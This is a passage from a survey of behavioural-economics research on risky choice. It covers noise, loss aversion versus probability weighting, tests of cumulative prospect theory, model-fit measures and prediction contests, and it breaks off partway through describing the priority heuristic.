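In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, however, the share fell from 80% to 35%. Noise of this kind can weaken a majority but can't reverse one if everyone has the same preferences. Even if people differ in their tastes and in how noisy their choices are, the share in the second choice would still be at least 55%. The 1979 result therefore needs another explanation, or noise that works differently in the two choices. When Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the second question, the split was 51 to 49, much closer to what noise alone would produce.

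McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem by asking for valuations. A researcher can ask what sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of 4,000, and then what prize, won with a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. Under independence the two answers should be the same, because someone who is indifferent between two options stays indifferent when the chances of winning are both divided by four. Noise may scatter the second answer more widely, but it needn't push the average up or down. Using this method, they found no systematic evidence of the effect. The method assumes that errors in valuations have no particular direction, and Echenique and Tserenjigmid argue that tests of this type are biased.

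### Noise that depends on the stakes

Researchers usually try to account for noise by estimating it together with risk aversion. Sung and Wincelberg's *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) shows that this can go wrong if the utility function has one of the standard forms.

In one of their examples, two people, Carla and Bob, each choose between a sure $10 and an even chance of $4 or $16. Carla's utility function, x^0.2/0.2, is more curved than Bob's, x^0.7/0.7, and Bob's choices are noisier. The model predicts that Carla takes the sure amount 65% of the time and Bob 62%, as we'd expect if Carla is more risk averse. But if we triple all the amounts, Carla takes the sure amount 69% of the time and Bob 74%.

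The reversal comes from the power functions. Tripling the amounts multiplies Carla's utility differences by 3^0.2, or about 1.25, and Bob's by 3^0.7, or about 2.16. The noise stays the same size, so Bob's choices become consistent much faster than Carla's. Both prefer the sure amount, and Bob now makes fewer mistakes.

Sung and Wincelberg prove that, with power or exponential utility, some pair of lotteries always produces such a reversal, however much noise each person has. This holds even if the noise varies between choices, as long as it varies continuously. A researcher who fitted the same model to the tripled choices would still estimate that Bob is the more risk tolerant of the two, even though he takes the sure amount more often. Prospect theory's usual value function is also a power function, so raising the stakes affects its utility differences in the same way.

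One proposed solution is to use other utility functions, such as a sum of two power functions. With these, if two people have the same noise, the more risk-averse one always chooses the safer lottery more often. Varying the stakes in the experiment would also show whether the person who chooses the safer lottery more often at some stakes chooses it less often at others, as the standard models predict.

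### Differences between people

A 60% share for one option could mean that everyone chooses it 60% of the time, or that 60% of people always choose it and the rest never do. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) describes a snack experiment in which participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. If all participants had the same tastes, the last figure should have been at least 84%, because KitKat ranks further above fruit snacks than above M&M's. It may have been lower because people find it hard to compare chocolate with fruit.

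But people who never hesitate could produce exactly the same figures.

| Share of people | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit snacks |
| 23% | Fruit snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit snacks | M&M's |

Si developed a test of whether differences in taste could explain a set of pooled choices. Differences in taste can't explain, for instance, people choosing A over B and B over C 90% of the time but A over C only 60% of the time. Some of those comparisons must be harder than others. In the snack experiment and another on judging images, differences in taste could explain the data well. To find out whether they actually do, researchers need to ask the same person the same question many times.

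### Loss aversion that looks like probability weighting

Two corrections can be indistinguishable even without noise. In Kőszegi and Rabin's choice-acclimating equilibrium, a person's reference point is the lottery itself. If the lottery pays x with probability p and a smaller amount y otherwise, her total utility is her ordinary expected utility, p·u(x) + (1−p)·u(y), plus a term for her feelings of gain and loss.

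With probability p(1−p), she gets x and compares it with y, which is a gain worth η[u(x) − u(y)]. With the same probability, she gets y and compares it with x, which is a loss worth ηλ[u(x) − u(y)]. The net effect is

−η(λ − 1)·p(1−p)·[u(x) − u(y)].

Writing Λ for η(λ − 1), the value of the lottery is

V = u(y) + [p − Λp(1−p)]·[u(x) − u(y)].

In rank-dependent utility, the value is u(y) + w(p)·[u(x) − u(y)]. The two formulas are identical if

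w(p) = p − Λp(1−p).

A person who weights probabilities this way and has no feelings about gains and losses therefore makes the same choices as the loss-averse person. *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence* (Masatlioglu and Raymond, 2016) proves that the equivalence also holds for lotteries with more than two outcomes if Λ is between −1 and 1. Outside this range, the person sometimes prefers a dominated lottery. With η = 1, for instance, λ can't exceed 2 if Λ is to stay within the range. At λ = 2.25, the weight on a 10% chance is −0.0125, so with linear utility she would pay 31 cents to avoid a free ticket with a 10% chance of $25.

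The equivalence also limits what this kind of loss aversion can explain. When Λ is positive, the weight on the better outcome is below its probability p for every p between 0 and 1, and the shortfall is the same at p and 1 − p. With Λ = 0.5 and linear utility, a 10% chance of $25 is worth $1.38 and a 90% chance is worth $21.38, each $1.12 below its expected value. A negative Λ raises both values above expected value by equal amounts. No single Λ can overweight small chances and underweight large ones, so the fourfold pattern requires another kind of weighting.

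Because the loss-averse person has rank-dependent preferences, Safra and Segal's calibration results also apply to her. Suppose she becomes less risk averse as her wealth rises, and would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 on top of any other gamble over a wide range of wealth. She must then also refuse a gamble with a 0.54% chance of losing $20,000 and otherwise a gain of almost $100,000. Masatlioglu and Raymond conclude that avoiding such results requires a nonlinear gain-loss function.

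Testing more lotteries can rule out the weighting function above, but it can't show whether loss aversion or pessimism about probabilities produces it. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to change what people expect while keeping the options the same, as Campos-Mercade and colleagues did. The explanations are equivalent only if the reference point is the chosen lottery, because a weighting function doesn't depend on earlier expectations.

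Other theories of disappointment also look like probability weighting when lotteries have only two outcomes. In Faruk Gul's version, people compare what they get with the certainty equivalent of the lottery. Masatlioglu and Raymond suggest telling the theories apart by mixing lotteries. If a person with Gul's preferences finds two lotteries equally good, she likes a coin toss between them just as much. Someone with Kőszegi and Rabin's preferences and λ above 1 may like the coin toss less, and never likes it more.

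### Insurance deductibles

In *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (2013), Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues ran into several of these problems when they studied the deductibles that 4,170 American households had chosen for car and home insurance. A deductible is the part of a claim that the customer pays, and a lower one comes with a higher premium. They estimated each household's chance of a claim from more than a million yearly records.

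A household with wealth W that pays a premium P for a deductible d either pays P alone or, with probability μ, pays P + d. The researchers assumed that it values this as

(1 − Ω)·u(W − P) + Ω·u(W − P − d),

where Ω is the weight it gives to having a claim. Under expected utility, Ω equals μ.

A single choice can't distinguish a high probability weight, Ω, from a sharply curved utility function. Suppose a household has a 5% chance of a claim and will pay up to $50 to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500. It might be risk neutral and give the claim a weight of 10%, or weight the claim correctly and have a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.00222. The risk-neutral household would pay $25 more to go from $500 to $250, but the risk-averse one would pay only $18.61 more, because curvature matters less for smaller losses. Barseghyan and colleagues could therefore separate the two explanations using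 menus with at least three deductibles and differences in premiums that they assumed were unrelated to taste.

They found that households act as if claims were much more likely than they are. At a 5% chance of a claim, lowering the deductible from $1,000 to $500 saves $25 on average. A household would pay $34.80 for the lower deductible with the estimated curvature alone, $55.60 with the estimated weights alone, and $75.28 with both. The last figure is almost $10 more than $25 plus the two separate effects, so here too the correction can't be split exactly into a part for curvature and a part for weights.

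Ordinary loss aversion can't explain these choices. Every outcome is a loss relative to present wealth, so λ multiplies everything and doesn't affect which deductible is best. Loss aversion relative to expectations can affect the choice, and it implies Ω = μ + Λμ(1−μ), the earlier formula written for the bad outcome.

| Chance of a claim | Estimated weight Ω | Λ needed to explain it alone | Probability weight if Λ = 1 |
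|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.3% | 3.2 | 4.2% |
| 5% | 11.1% | 1.3 | 5.7% |
| 10% | 15.6% | 0.6 | 8.1% |

Loss aversion can't be the whole explanation, because the same Λ doesn't fit every row. Barseghyan and colleagues reject both loss aversion and Gul's disappointment aversion as sole explanations.

But loss aversion could still be part of the explanation. If a household has loss aversion Λ and a probability weight π, then Ω = π[1 + Λ(1 − π)]. For each Λ, some π fits the estimates perfectly. The second column gives these probability weights for Λ = 0, and the last column for Λ = 1. A household with Λ = 1 and the weights in the last column overweights a 2% chance but underweights a 10% chance, and it would choose the same deductibles as a household with no loss aversion and the weights in the second column.

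To estimate both loss aversion and probability weighting, a researcher has to assume a formula for the weights. In one working paper, Barseghyan and colleagues reported separate estimates and described loss aversion as "nonexistent". In their June 2011 draft, they instead warned that the data could not separate the two without strong assumptions of this sort.

The estimates also depend on the assumed amount of noise. When the researchers halved the noise from its estimated level, the estimated weights rose further above the true probabilities and the curvature of utility almost disappeared. The overweighting appeared in all their checks, so it is much better supported than the estimate of risk aversion.

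The choices also do not show whether households know their risks. One household may know that it has a 5% chance of a claim but give that chance a weight of 11%, while another simply believes the chance is 11%. Both choose the same deductible, but telling them the true figure would help only the second.

### Using bets to reveal mistakes

*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) proposes using bets to detect such errors. Suppose a fair coin has just come up heads six times. A person can bet on tails, which pays $1 with probability 0.45 if tails comes up, or on heads, which pays $1 with probability 0.55 if heads comes up. If she bets on tails, she must think tails is more likely than heads. A researcher can find her exact belief by varying these probabilities.

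The method assumes only that she prefers a higher chance of winning the dollar and doesn't care about the coin itself. It works even if she weights probabilities, because both bets have the same prize. In principle, similar bets on insurance claims could tell the two households apart. But Kőszegi and Rabin warn that bets mislead if a person already has a stake in the event. A household that must pay a deductible after an accident may value an extra dollar more in that case, and so bet on an accident it doesn't expect.

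Once we know a person's mistake, we can sometimes recover her preferences. In Kőszegi and Rabin's example, Giles chooses between amounts that depend on a coin toss by maximising

½·√(amount if heads) + ½·√(amount if tails).

Fiona does the same before she has seen any tosses, but after six heads she uses 0.45 for heads and 0.55 for tails, and after six tails she reverses them. After six heads, she'll choose a bet that pays $9 on heads and $11 on tails over one that pays $11 on heads and $9.20 on tails, even though her choice is worth 10 cents less on average. If she wrongly believes that tails is "due" after a run of heads, or heads after a run of tails, all her choices fit the same square-root utility function as Giles's. Without allowing for that belief, her preferences look erratic.

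Economists could instead explain Fiona's choices as a rational taste for betting against runs. Kőszegi and Rabin find this far-fetched and prefer a theory of mistakes that also explains her other behaviour. Suppose that after six heads she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and after six tails she asks for the reverse. If she mistakenly expects runs to end, we can infer that she prefers blueberries, because she assigns them to the outcome she thinks is more likely. If her tastes themselves depended on the coin, we could not infer which berry she prefers.

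Researchers can also have people bet on their own future choices by offering a small payment if they later choose a particular option, which they pick in advance. Suppose a woman picks exercising but always ends up watching television. If the payment is too small to change what she does, she has mispredicted her own behaviour. The method works less well when her future choice is uncertain, because she may use the bet to give herself a reason to exercise.

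Even a clear mistake doesn't always reveal what a person wants. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine a pregnant woman who expects and wants to give birth without anaesthetic, but asks for it during labour. She may have underestimated the pain, in which case her later choice is the better guide to her welfare, or she may have lacked the self-control to carry out her plan, in which case her earlier choice is. Her wrong prediction fits both explanations equally well, so we need evidence from other situations in which they predict different behaviour.

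The difficulty remains even if we assume that people never make mistakes. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a person who always chooses cake over a painful death, but who would be happiest if someone imposed the painful death on her. Her choices could never refute this, because it concerns how she would feel when she has no choice. We dismiss the idea because it is absurd, and standard welfare economics also relies on such judgments.

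### Why simplicity doesn't settle the matter

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more general result in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They asked whether a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do, if people don't always act in their own interest.

Even a complete list of what a person would do in every situation does not, on its own, rule out any goal. Suppose we explain the list with a goal and a decision procedure, which turns goals into actions. For any goal, some procedure fits the list, because a procedure can ignore the goal and produce the listed actions.

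One way to choose between explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. If a goal and a procedure together produce b, a program that describes both can generate b with a few extra instructions to apply the procedure to the goal. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of b.

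But some absurd explanations are almost as short as that:

- The person's only goal is to do exactly what b lists, and she pursues it perfectly.
- She has no goals, and her procedure produces b anyway.
- Her goal is to avoid doing what b lists, and she always does the worst thing for that goal.

Each of these needs only a description of b and a few fixed instructions. For Ann, who values a 10% chance of $25 at $3.70, the three explanations are that she wants to give exactly this answer, that she wants nothing, and that she wants to give any answer but this one. The sensible explanation, that she wants money and misjudges small chances, can't be shorter than these by more than a fixed amount. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is probably longer, because it has to specify which parts of her behaviour are errors.

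The theorem shows that we can't rely on simplicity to exclude the absurd explanations. It doesn't show that they are always simpler in practice, because the size of the fixed amount depends on the programming language. Testing predictions can't exclude them either, since all these explanations predict the same choices in every situation.

Kőszegi and Rabin also appeal to simplicity when they say that Fiona believes in a false pattern. But they have already assumed that she values money equally whichever way the coin lands. That assumption rules out a taste for betting against runs, so they use simplicity only to choose among theories of her mistake.

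Another option is to ask people what they were trying to do. Nielsen, in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked participants which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then let them reconsider lottery choices that broke those axioms. Many changed their choices to satisfy the axioms. This is evidence that the original choices were mistakes, if people's considered answers are a better guide to what they want than their first ones.

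## Testing the fitted model on new choices

A formula may be wrong even when the data can determine every parameter. Researchers often choose the formula that best fits people's answers, but a flexible formula can fit best even when it is false.

### Why a good fit can mislead

*Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated people, whose true preferences are known. The simulated people state noisy certainty equivalents for 50 two-outcome lotteries. In one set of 10,000 simulations, they maximise expected utility with the utility function (ω + x)^α. In another set, they have a linear utility function and weight probabilities by exp[−δ(−ln p)^γ].

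AIC is a standard score that rewards fit and deducts a penalty for each free parameter. Both theories have two free parameters, so AIC selects whichever fits better. It selects the right theory more than 99% of the time when people actually weight probabilities, but only 48% of the time, about chance, when they actually maximise expected utility.

α and ω have almost the same effect because both bend the utility function. But δ and γ control the height and shape of the weighting function separately, so the theory that uses them can fit the noise as well as the pattern.

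Cueva also tests each theory by fitting it to four fifths of the answers and predicting the rest, but this method identifies expected utility only 68% of the time. The data barely distinguish α from ω, so their estimates and the resulting predictions are unstable.

Cueva penalises each theory for all the answers it could have fitted. For every possible set of answers, we take the probability the theory gives that set with the parameters that best fit it. The penalty is the logarithm of the sum of these probabilities. A theory's score is this penalty plus the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the actual answers, and lower scores are better. Suppose the data will be a single choice between A and B. A theory that always gives A a 90% chance has a total of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so its penalty is log 1 = 0. A theory that can give A any chance from 0 to 100% has a total of 1 + 1 = 2, so its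 penalty is log 2 = 0.69. If the person chooses A, the flexible theory fits perfectly but still scores 0.69, while the rigid theory scores −log 0.9 = 0.11 and so does better.

In the simulations, this penalty is 1.88 for expected utility and 5.12 for probability weighting, and the method finds the true theory 99% of the time in both cases. On real certainty equivalents, it favours simple probability-weighting models over fuller versions of prospect theory.

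### Completeness and restrictiveness

An older approach measures fit and flexibility separately. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define a model's completeness as the share of the predictable variation that it captures:

completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error).

The naive error is the error of a simple benchmark such as expected value. The lowest possible error is above zero because people give different answers to the same question. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate this lowest error with machine learning.

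*How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) adds a measure of restrictiveness. We generate many random sets of answers within broad limits and fit the model to each. Restrictiveness is the average share of the naive benchmark's error that remains after fitting. A model that can fit anything scores 0, and one that never improves on the benchmark scores 1. The paper recommends reporting both numbers, since a model should fit only the choices people actually make.

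Suppose people's average answers for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of $25 are $4, $9 and $17. We can compare the made-up rule k × (½ − p) × the prize with a straight-line value function and a two-parameter weighting function, w/(1 − w) = δ·[p/(1 − p)]^γ. Made-up answers could be, for example, $5, $15 and $24.

| Model | Completeness for the average answers | Share of naive error left for the made-up answers |
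|---|---|---|
| Made-up rule, one parameter | 55% | 97% |
| Weighting function, two parameters | 99% | 9% |

The weighting function does much better with the average answers, but it would have done well with the made-up ones too, so its 99% completeness is less impressive than it looks. If individual answers typically differ from the average by $4, its predictions will also miss them by about $4, but this error doesn't lower its completeness.

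With real data, completeness tends to be high. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) lists several studies in which economic models were nearly complete, including some on certainty equivalents for lotteries with two or three outcomes. So there is little left to discover about people's average answers for such lotteries. But Fudenberg and colleagues stress that completeness depends on which experiments we include, and a model can be nearly complete for simple lotteries but do badly on others.

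The two measures don't determine which model to choose when one is more complete and the other more restrictive, as in the table. Completeness is also calculated using the model's best-fitting parameters, which are chosen after the fact. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a stricter version of completeness for theories that also specify how likely each parameter value is. A theory then scores lower if it gives a lot of weight to values that predict badly.

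### Splitting an outcome

We can also look for choices that a theory forbids whatever its parameters. Cumulative prospect theory never gives a dominated lottery the higher value. It also treats a 10% chance of $12 exactly like two separate 5% chances of $12. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum designed choices that test both properties, such as this one:

- Lottery A: a 90% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $14 and a 5% chance of $12.
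- Lottery B: an 85% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $90 and a 10% chance of $12.

A dominates B. To see this, start from a 90% chance of $96 and a 10% chance of $12. A raises half of the $12 chance to $14, while B lowers a small part of the $96 chance to $90. Yet most people chose B, in all 12 formats that Birnbaum tried in one study. He then split the outcomes further, so that the two lotteries lined up:

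| | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $96 | $96 | $14 | $12 |
| B | $96 | $90 | $12 | $12 |

Now most people chose A, although neither lottery had changed.

Birnbaum explains this with a model called TAX. Each line of a lottery starts with a weight of p^0.7 and passes 1/(n + 1) of that weight to every line with a lower payoff, where n is the number of lines. The value of the lottery is the weighted average of its payoffs. The next table compares TAX with both versions of prospect theory, using the 1992 parameters. The predictions for the 1979 version are based on the assumption that people neither merge equal prizes nor notice dominance.

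| Theory | A, three lines | B, three lines | A, four lines | B, four lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | $70.3 | $69.7 | $70.3 | $69.7 |
| 1979 weights, without editing | $70.4 | $75.8 | $76.9 | $75.8 |
| TAX | $45.8 | $63.1 | $53.1 | $51.4 |

TAX and the unedited 1979 formula both predict the reversal. Cumulative prospect theory can't, because its weights were designed to make the mistake impossible.

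It is less clear how general these splitting effects are. Bernheim and Sprenger point out that Birnbaum's choices were hypothetical. In their own experiment, they paid participants according to their answers. Some participants valued a lottery with a 60% chance of $30 and a 40% chance of $20, and others valued the same lottery with the $30 split into two 30% chances. They found no splitting effect. But the payments may not explain the difference, because their participants valued one lottery at a time, while Birnbaum's compared two.

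### Do ranks matter?

Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, test whether an outcome's weight depends on its rank, as the 1992 theory assumes and the 1979 theory does not.

A lottery offers a 40% chance of X, a 30% chance of $24 and a 30% chance of $18. If we raise the $24 to $29, how much would we have to cut the $18 to make the new lottery exactly as good as the old one? Someone who cares only about expected value would say $5, since the two payoffs are equally likely.

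X stays the same in both lotteries, so under expected utility its size can't affect the cut. In cumulative prospect theory, X can affect it by changing the ranking of the payoffs. If X is $23, the $24 is the best payoff and has a weight of w(0.3), or 0.318. If X is $30, the $24 is in the middle and has a weight of w(0.7) − w(0.4), or 0.164. The weight on the $18 is 0.466 in both cases. With the 1992 parameters, Bernheim and Sprenger calculate that the cut should fall by about half, from $3.22 to $1.67.

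The average cut hardly changed, from $4.32 when X was below $24 to $4.34 when it was above. Across this and two other sets of probabilities, the change ranged from −3% to +3%, and the researchers could rule out changes above 7% with 95% confidence. A standard calibration of the theory predicted falls of 22% to 46%.

Bernheim and Sprenger also checked whether the cuts stayed constant because these people didn't distort probabilities much, in which case ranks wouldn't matter. They changed the probabilities and left the ranks alone. The answers implied that the weighting function is about 19% flatter between 0.4 and 0.7 than between 0.7 and 0.9. But if weights depend on rank as the theory requires, the constant cuts imply that its average slope is the same over both ranges, so the theory can't accommodate both results. Kőszegi and Rabin's model of uncertain expectations also fails the test,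 because it predicts a jump in the cut even without probability weighting.

In a third experiment, Bernheim and Sprenger split one payoff into two slightly different ones, for example by replacing a 60% chance of $30 with a 30% chance of a little more and a 30% chance of a little less. People valued the split lottery noticeably less than the original, whereas the 1979 weights imply that it should be worth noticeably more and the 1992 weights imply almost no change. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people use weights like those of 1979 but also dislike lotteries with many outcomes, because such lotteries are harder to understand.

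### The defence of rank dependence

Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment*, argue that the main experiment didn't measure preferences. Each participant answered 980 questions, mostly about nearly identical lotteries, and a careful answer might gain them a 30% chance of an extra $4 or so. They could well have looked for a shortcut, and an obvious one was to ignore X, which had its own column on the page and was the same in both lotteries. Anyone who ignored X would answer as if ranks didn't matter to them.

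Abdellaoui and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that did find rank dependence. In 1997, Elke Weber and Britt Kirsner asked people to price lotteries instead of choosing between them, which makes it harder to cancel a common payoff. In 2007, Enrico Diecidue, Peter Wakker and Marcel Zeelenberg used larger differences between the options. Their main results supported rank dependence, although some weights changed even when the ranks did not.

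Bernheim and Sprenger had anticipated the point about cancelling and run a supplementary experiment with no common payoff, where they again found no sign of rank dependence. Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, then ran seven new versions online with 697 people. They added diagrams and training in probability. In six versions people made only nine decisions, and in five the payoffs were 4 or 16 times as large. They also tested low values of X, for which the predicted effect is largest.

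| X | Cut predicted by the 1992 parameters | Average cut in the seven versions |
|---|---|---|
| $3, the lowest payoff | $9.40 | $4.47 |
| $22, the middle payoff | $3.22 | $4.34 |
| $31, the highest payoff | $1.67 | $4.39 |

The table shows the original payoffs, with the cuts rescaled where the researchers raised the $24 by more than $5. They also changed X by a dollar in one lottery so that nothing cancelled exactly, and the results were almost the same.

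Wakker (2024), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)*, replies that most of these versions raised the payoffs when they needed to raise the difference between the two lotteries. Multiplying every payoff by four gives people no more reason to think carefully if the lotteries still differ by only about $5. Two versions had a larger difference, but only one of them, with a difference of $20, gave people a chance to win real money. Wakker suspects that this version shows significant rank dependence.

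There is some evidence for this. In that version, the average cut was $3.52 when X was in the middle and $4.07 when it was highest, a gap of about two standard errors. But the 1992 weights predict a much smaller cut when X is highest, not a larger one. Bernheim and colleagues also report 42 comparisons of this kind, so we would expect about two gaps of this size by chance.

Wakker accepts that a correct analysis of the original experiment would probably show violations of cumulative prospect theory. He sees them as another form of the splitting effects that psychologists already knew about, and he has compiled a list of 59 published violations. He defends the theory because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Weights that ignore rank can give absurd values, as in his lottery with 99 prizes. He also cites studies in which people prefer lotteries with more gains, the opposite of what Bernheim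 and Sprenger suggest.

Both sides have a point, because they judge the theory by different standards. Rank dependence has done badly at describing how people trade off payoffs in three-outcome lotteries, even in tests where it had several chances to succeed. But economists still have no accepted alternative formula that they can apply to lotteries with many outcomes without getting nonsensical results.

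### Prediction contests

Finding choices that a theory forbids shows where it fails, but not how much those failures matter overall. To address this, Ido Erev, Ori Plonsky and colleagues held open competitions in 2015 and 2018. They published people's choices in one set of problems and invited other researchers to predict choices in a new set. The problems covered many known anomalies, including Allais's. People faced each problem 25 times, and after the first few rounds they began to see what each option had paid.

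The organisers supplied a model of their own, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), as a benchmark. A variant of it won the 2015 contest. In BEAST, a person prefers option A to option B if

[difference in expected value] + [difference in average payoff over a few imagined draws] + noise

is positive. Some of the imagined draws use the true probabilities, but others treat all outcomes as equally likely, consider only the worst outcome, or consider only whether a payoff is a gain or a loss. Once people have seen results, they also draw on what they remember.

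Suppose Ann chooses between her ticket, a 10% chance of $25, and a sure $3. The ticket's expected value is $0.50 less than the sure amount. Suppose she also imagines two draws from the ticket. One treats the outcomes as equally likely and gives $25, and the other considers only the worst outcome and gives $0. The draws average $12.50, which is $9.50 more than the sure amount. Adding the two differences gives +$9, so without noise she takes the ticket. If both draws give $0, the sum is −$3.50 and she takes the $3.

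BEAST keeps expected value intact and adds a separate term, with no weighting function or curved value function, so it is closer to a literal baseline plus a correction than prospect theory is. But the correction is partly random, and it changes with experience. People tend to overweight rare events that they only read about and underweight them once they rely on experience, and a fixed weighting function can't reproduce this change.

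In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected choices for nearly 10,000 problems, enough to train neural networks, which can approximate almost any formula. Networks that kept the form of prospect theory but learned their own value and weighting functions predicted choices only somewhat better than the usual formulas. Predictions improved much more when the functions could depend on the other lottery in the choice. Wakker lists this study among those in which weights that ignore rank may do as well as cumulative ones for lotteries with up to about four outcomes.

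The formula C(L) = V(L) − B(L) gives each lottery a single correction, whatever the alternative. If the value of Ann's ticket depends on what she could have instead, its correction does too, so a correction estimated from choices between the ticket and sure amounts may be wrong when the alternative is another lottery.

Theory remained useful even with more data. The hybrid model that won the 2018 contest used BEAST's predictions and related quantities as inputs to a machine-learning algorithm. In 2025, Plonsky and colleagues reported that this hybrid also predicted Peterson's data better than neural networks that used no behavioural theory.

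### How few rules are enough?

The best predictors combine many influences on choice. *How Many Mechanisms?* (Seror, 2026) examines whether a few simple ones account for most of the predictive accuracy, using the 2018 contest data, in which 686 people made between 400 and 560 choices each.

Seror begins with six rules that have no parameters. Three of them pick the lottery with the better worst outcome, best outcome or most likely outcome. The salience rule picks the lottery favoured by the payoff comparison with the largest contrast. The other two pick the lottery that avoids regret (missing out on a larger payoff from the other lottery) or disappointment (getting much less than the most likely payoff). Seror adds two trivial rules, "always choose left" and "always choose right", so that at least one rule fits any choice.

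The next step is to assign each choice to a rule that recommends it, using as few rules as possible. The index is the sum of the squared shares of choices assigned to each rule, so it equals 1 if one rule covers every choice. Someone who chooses left 60% of the time gets at least 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 from the trivial rules "always left" and "always right". If salience can account for 70% of her choices and "always right" for the other 30%, the index rises to 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, which is 0.06 more than the trivial rules give.

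The average index was 0.545, only 0.028 above the average of 0.517 from the trivial rules. Salience alone recovers about 40% of this excess, or about 0.011 on a scale that goes up to 1. Adding the most likely outcome raises the share to 71%, then adding regret raises it to 82%, and adding the best outcome raises it to 90%. About half of the participants had almost no excess. The index also shows only which rules can account for the choices, and people may not have followed any of them.

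The excess is small but larger than standard models produce. Seror fitted cumulative prospect theory to each person, without a separate parameter for loss aversion, and used the fitted models to simulate new choices. For 61.5% of people, the real choices were more concentrated than at least 95% of the simulations. With BEAST, the figure was 52.9%. The prospect theory figure falls to 23% if the simulations also vary which problems each person faced, so much of the evidence depends on the particular set of problems.

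Other datasets show the same pattern more weakly. In the 2015 contest data, which covered 279 people and different problems, the excess was 0.006, barely detectable. In an experiment by Aurélien Baillon and colleagues, 139 people made 70 choices each with no feedback, and the excess was 0.015. A model that gave each person in that experiment a separate reference point accounted for almost everyone's concentration. Seror suggests that the pattern is strongest in the 2018 data partly because the organisers chose those problems to bring out known anomalies.

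## Whether the correction describes how people decide

Under a literal reading of the 1992 version of prospect theory, Ann turns cumulative probabilities into weights, subtracts neighbouring weights from each other, turns payoffs into values, multiplies each value by its weight, adds the results, and repeats all this for the other lottery. Few people could do this on paper. But a formula can predict her choices without describing how she makes them, and economists call a model "as-if" when it is meant to do only that. Milton Friedman defended expected utility this way around 1950, arguing that the theory is sound if people choose as if they had made the calculation, whether or not they make it.

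### Adding parameters and calling them psychology

Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, accuse behavioural economists of relying on Friedman's defence while claiming that their assumptions are more realistic. The field's usual method, however, is to take an optimising formula, add a parameter with a psychological name, and estimate that parameter from choices.

Some critics see prospect theory as the latest stage of a long "repair program". Expected value could not explain why hardly anyone would pay much to play the St Petersburg game, whose expected value is infinite. Daniel Bernoulli repaired the theory in the eighteenth century by transforming the payoffs. When people's choices in Allais's problems contradicted expected utility, Kahneman and Tversky transformed the probabilities as well. Both repairs kept the weighted average, though there was little evidence that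 people calculate one when they choose.

Each repair also made the supposed calculation longer. If the complaint about expected utility is that nobody can do the sums, a longer formula does not answer it. The new parameter may also be only a new name for the behaviour. Suppose we infer from Ann's $3.70 that she gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.186, and then say that she values the ticket so highly because she overweights small chances. This explains nothing unless the 0.186 also predicts something else.

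Berg and Gigerenzer also object to the averaging itself. In a weighted sum, enough of one good thing can always make up for a lack of another. House hunters often don't choose this way, and may refuse to look at anything under 2,000 square feet, whatever the price. Such cut-offs save a lot of work, since fully ranking 20 houses with 10 features each could require 1,900 separate trade-offs.

These arguments are strongest against economists who claim to have found the causes of behaviour. Colin Camerer and George Loewenstein, for example, wrote in 2004 that the ultimate test of a theory is how accurately it identifies those causes, and a theory can't pass that test just by fitting people's choices well.

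One reply is that the description is accurate but is not a criticism. On this view, all the current models are as-if models, including the simple rules that Gigerenzer prefers, and their value lies in predicting and organising choices. Saying that people do the calculation unconsciously adds nothing, since the only evidence for it would be the same choices. This is a reasonable position for someone who wants to predict choices between familiar lotteries. It is less helpful when conditions change, because a model that doesn't describe causes gives no reason to expect its parameters to stay the same.

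A second reply is that the parts of prospect theory were not arbitrary. In *The Cognitive Turn in Behavioral Economics*, Enke (2024) describes the theory as a fairly reduced-form summary of behaviour, but one full of appeals to the psychology of perception. Kahneman and Tversky noted that people can more easily tell a 3° change in room temperature from a 6° change than a 13° change from a 16° change. They expected the same of money, which is why their value function flattens out. The analogy gives independent support for the shape of the value function, but not for multiplying values by decision weights and adding the results.

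### A rule without weights

Eduard Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed a different kind of model in 2006, the priority heuristic. For gains, a person compares two lotteries one feature at a time and stops as soon as a difference is large enough:

1. Compare the worst payoffs. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest payoff on offer, choose the lottery with the better one.
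2. Otherwise compare the chances of the worst payoffs. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the lottery where the worst is less likely.
3. Otherwise choose the lottery with the better best payoff, or, if those are equal, the one with the better chance of it.

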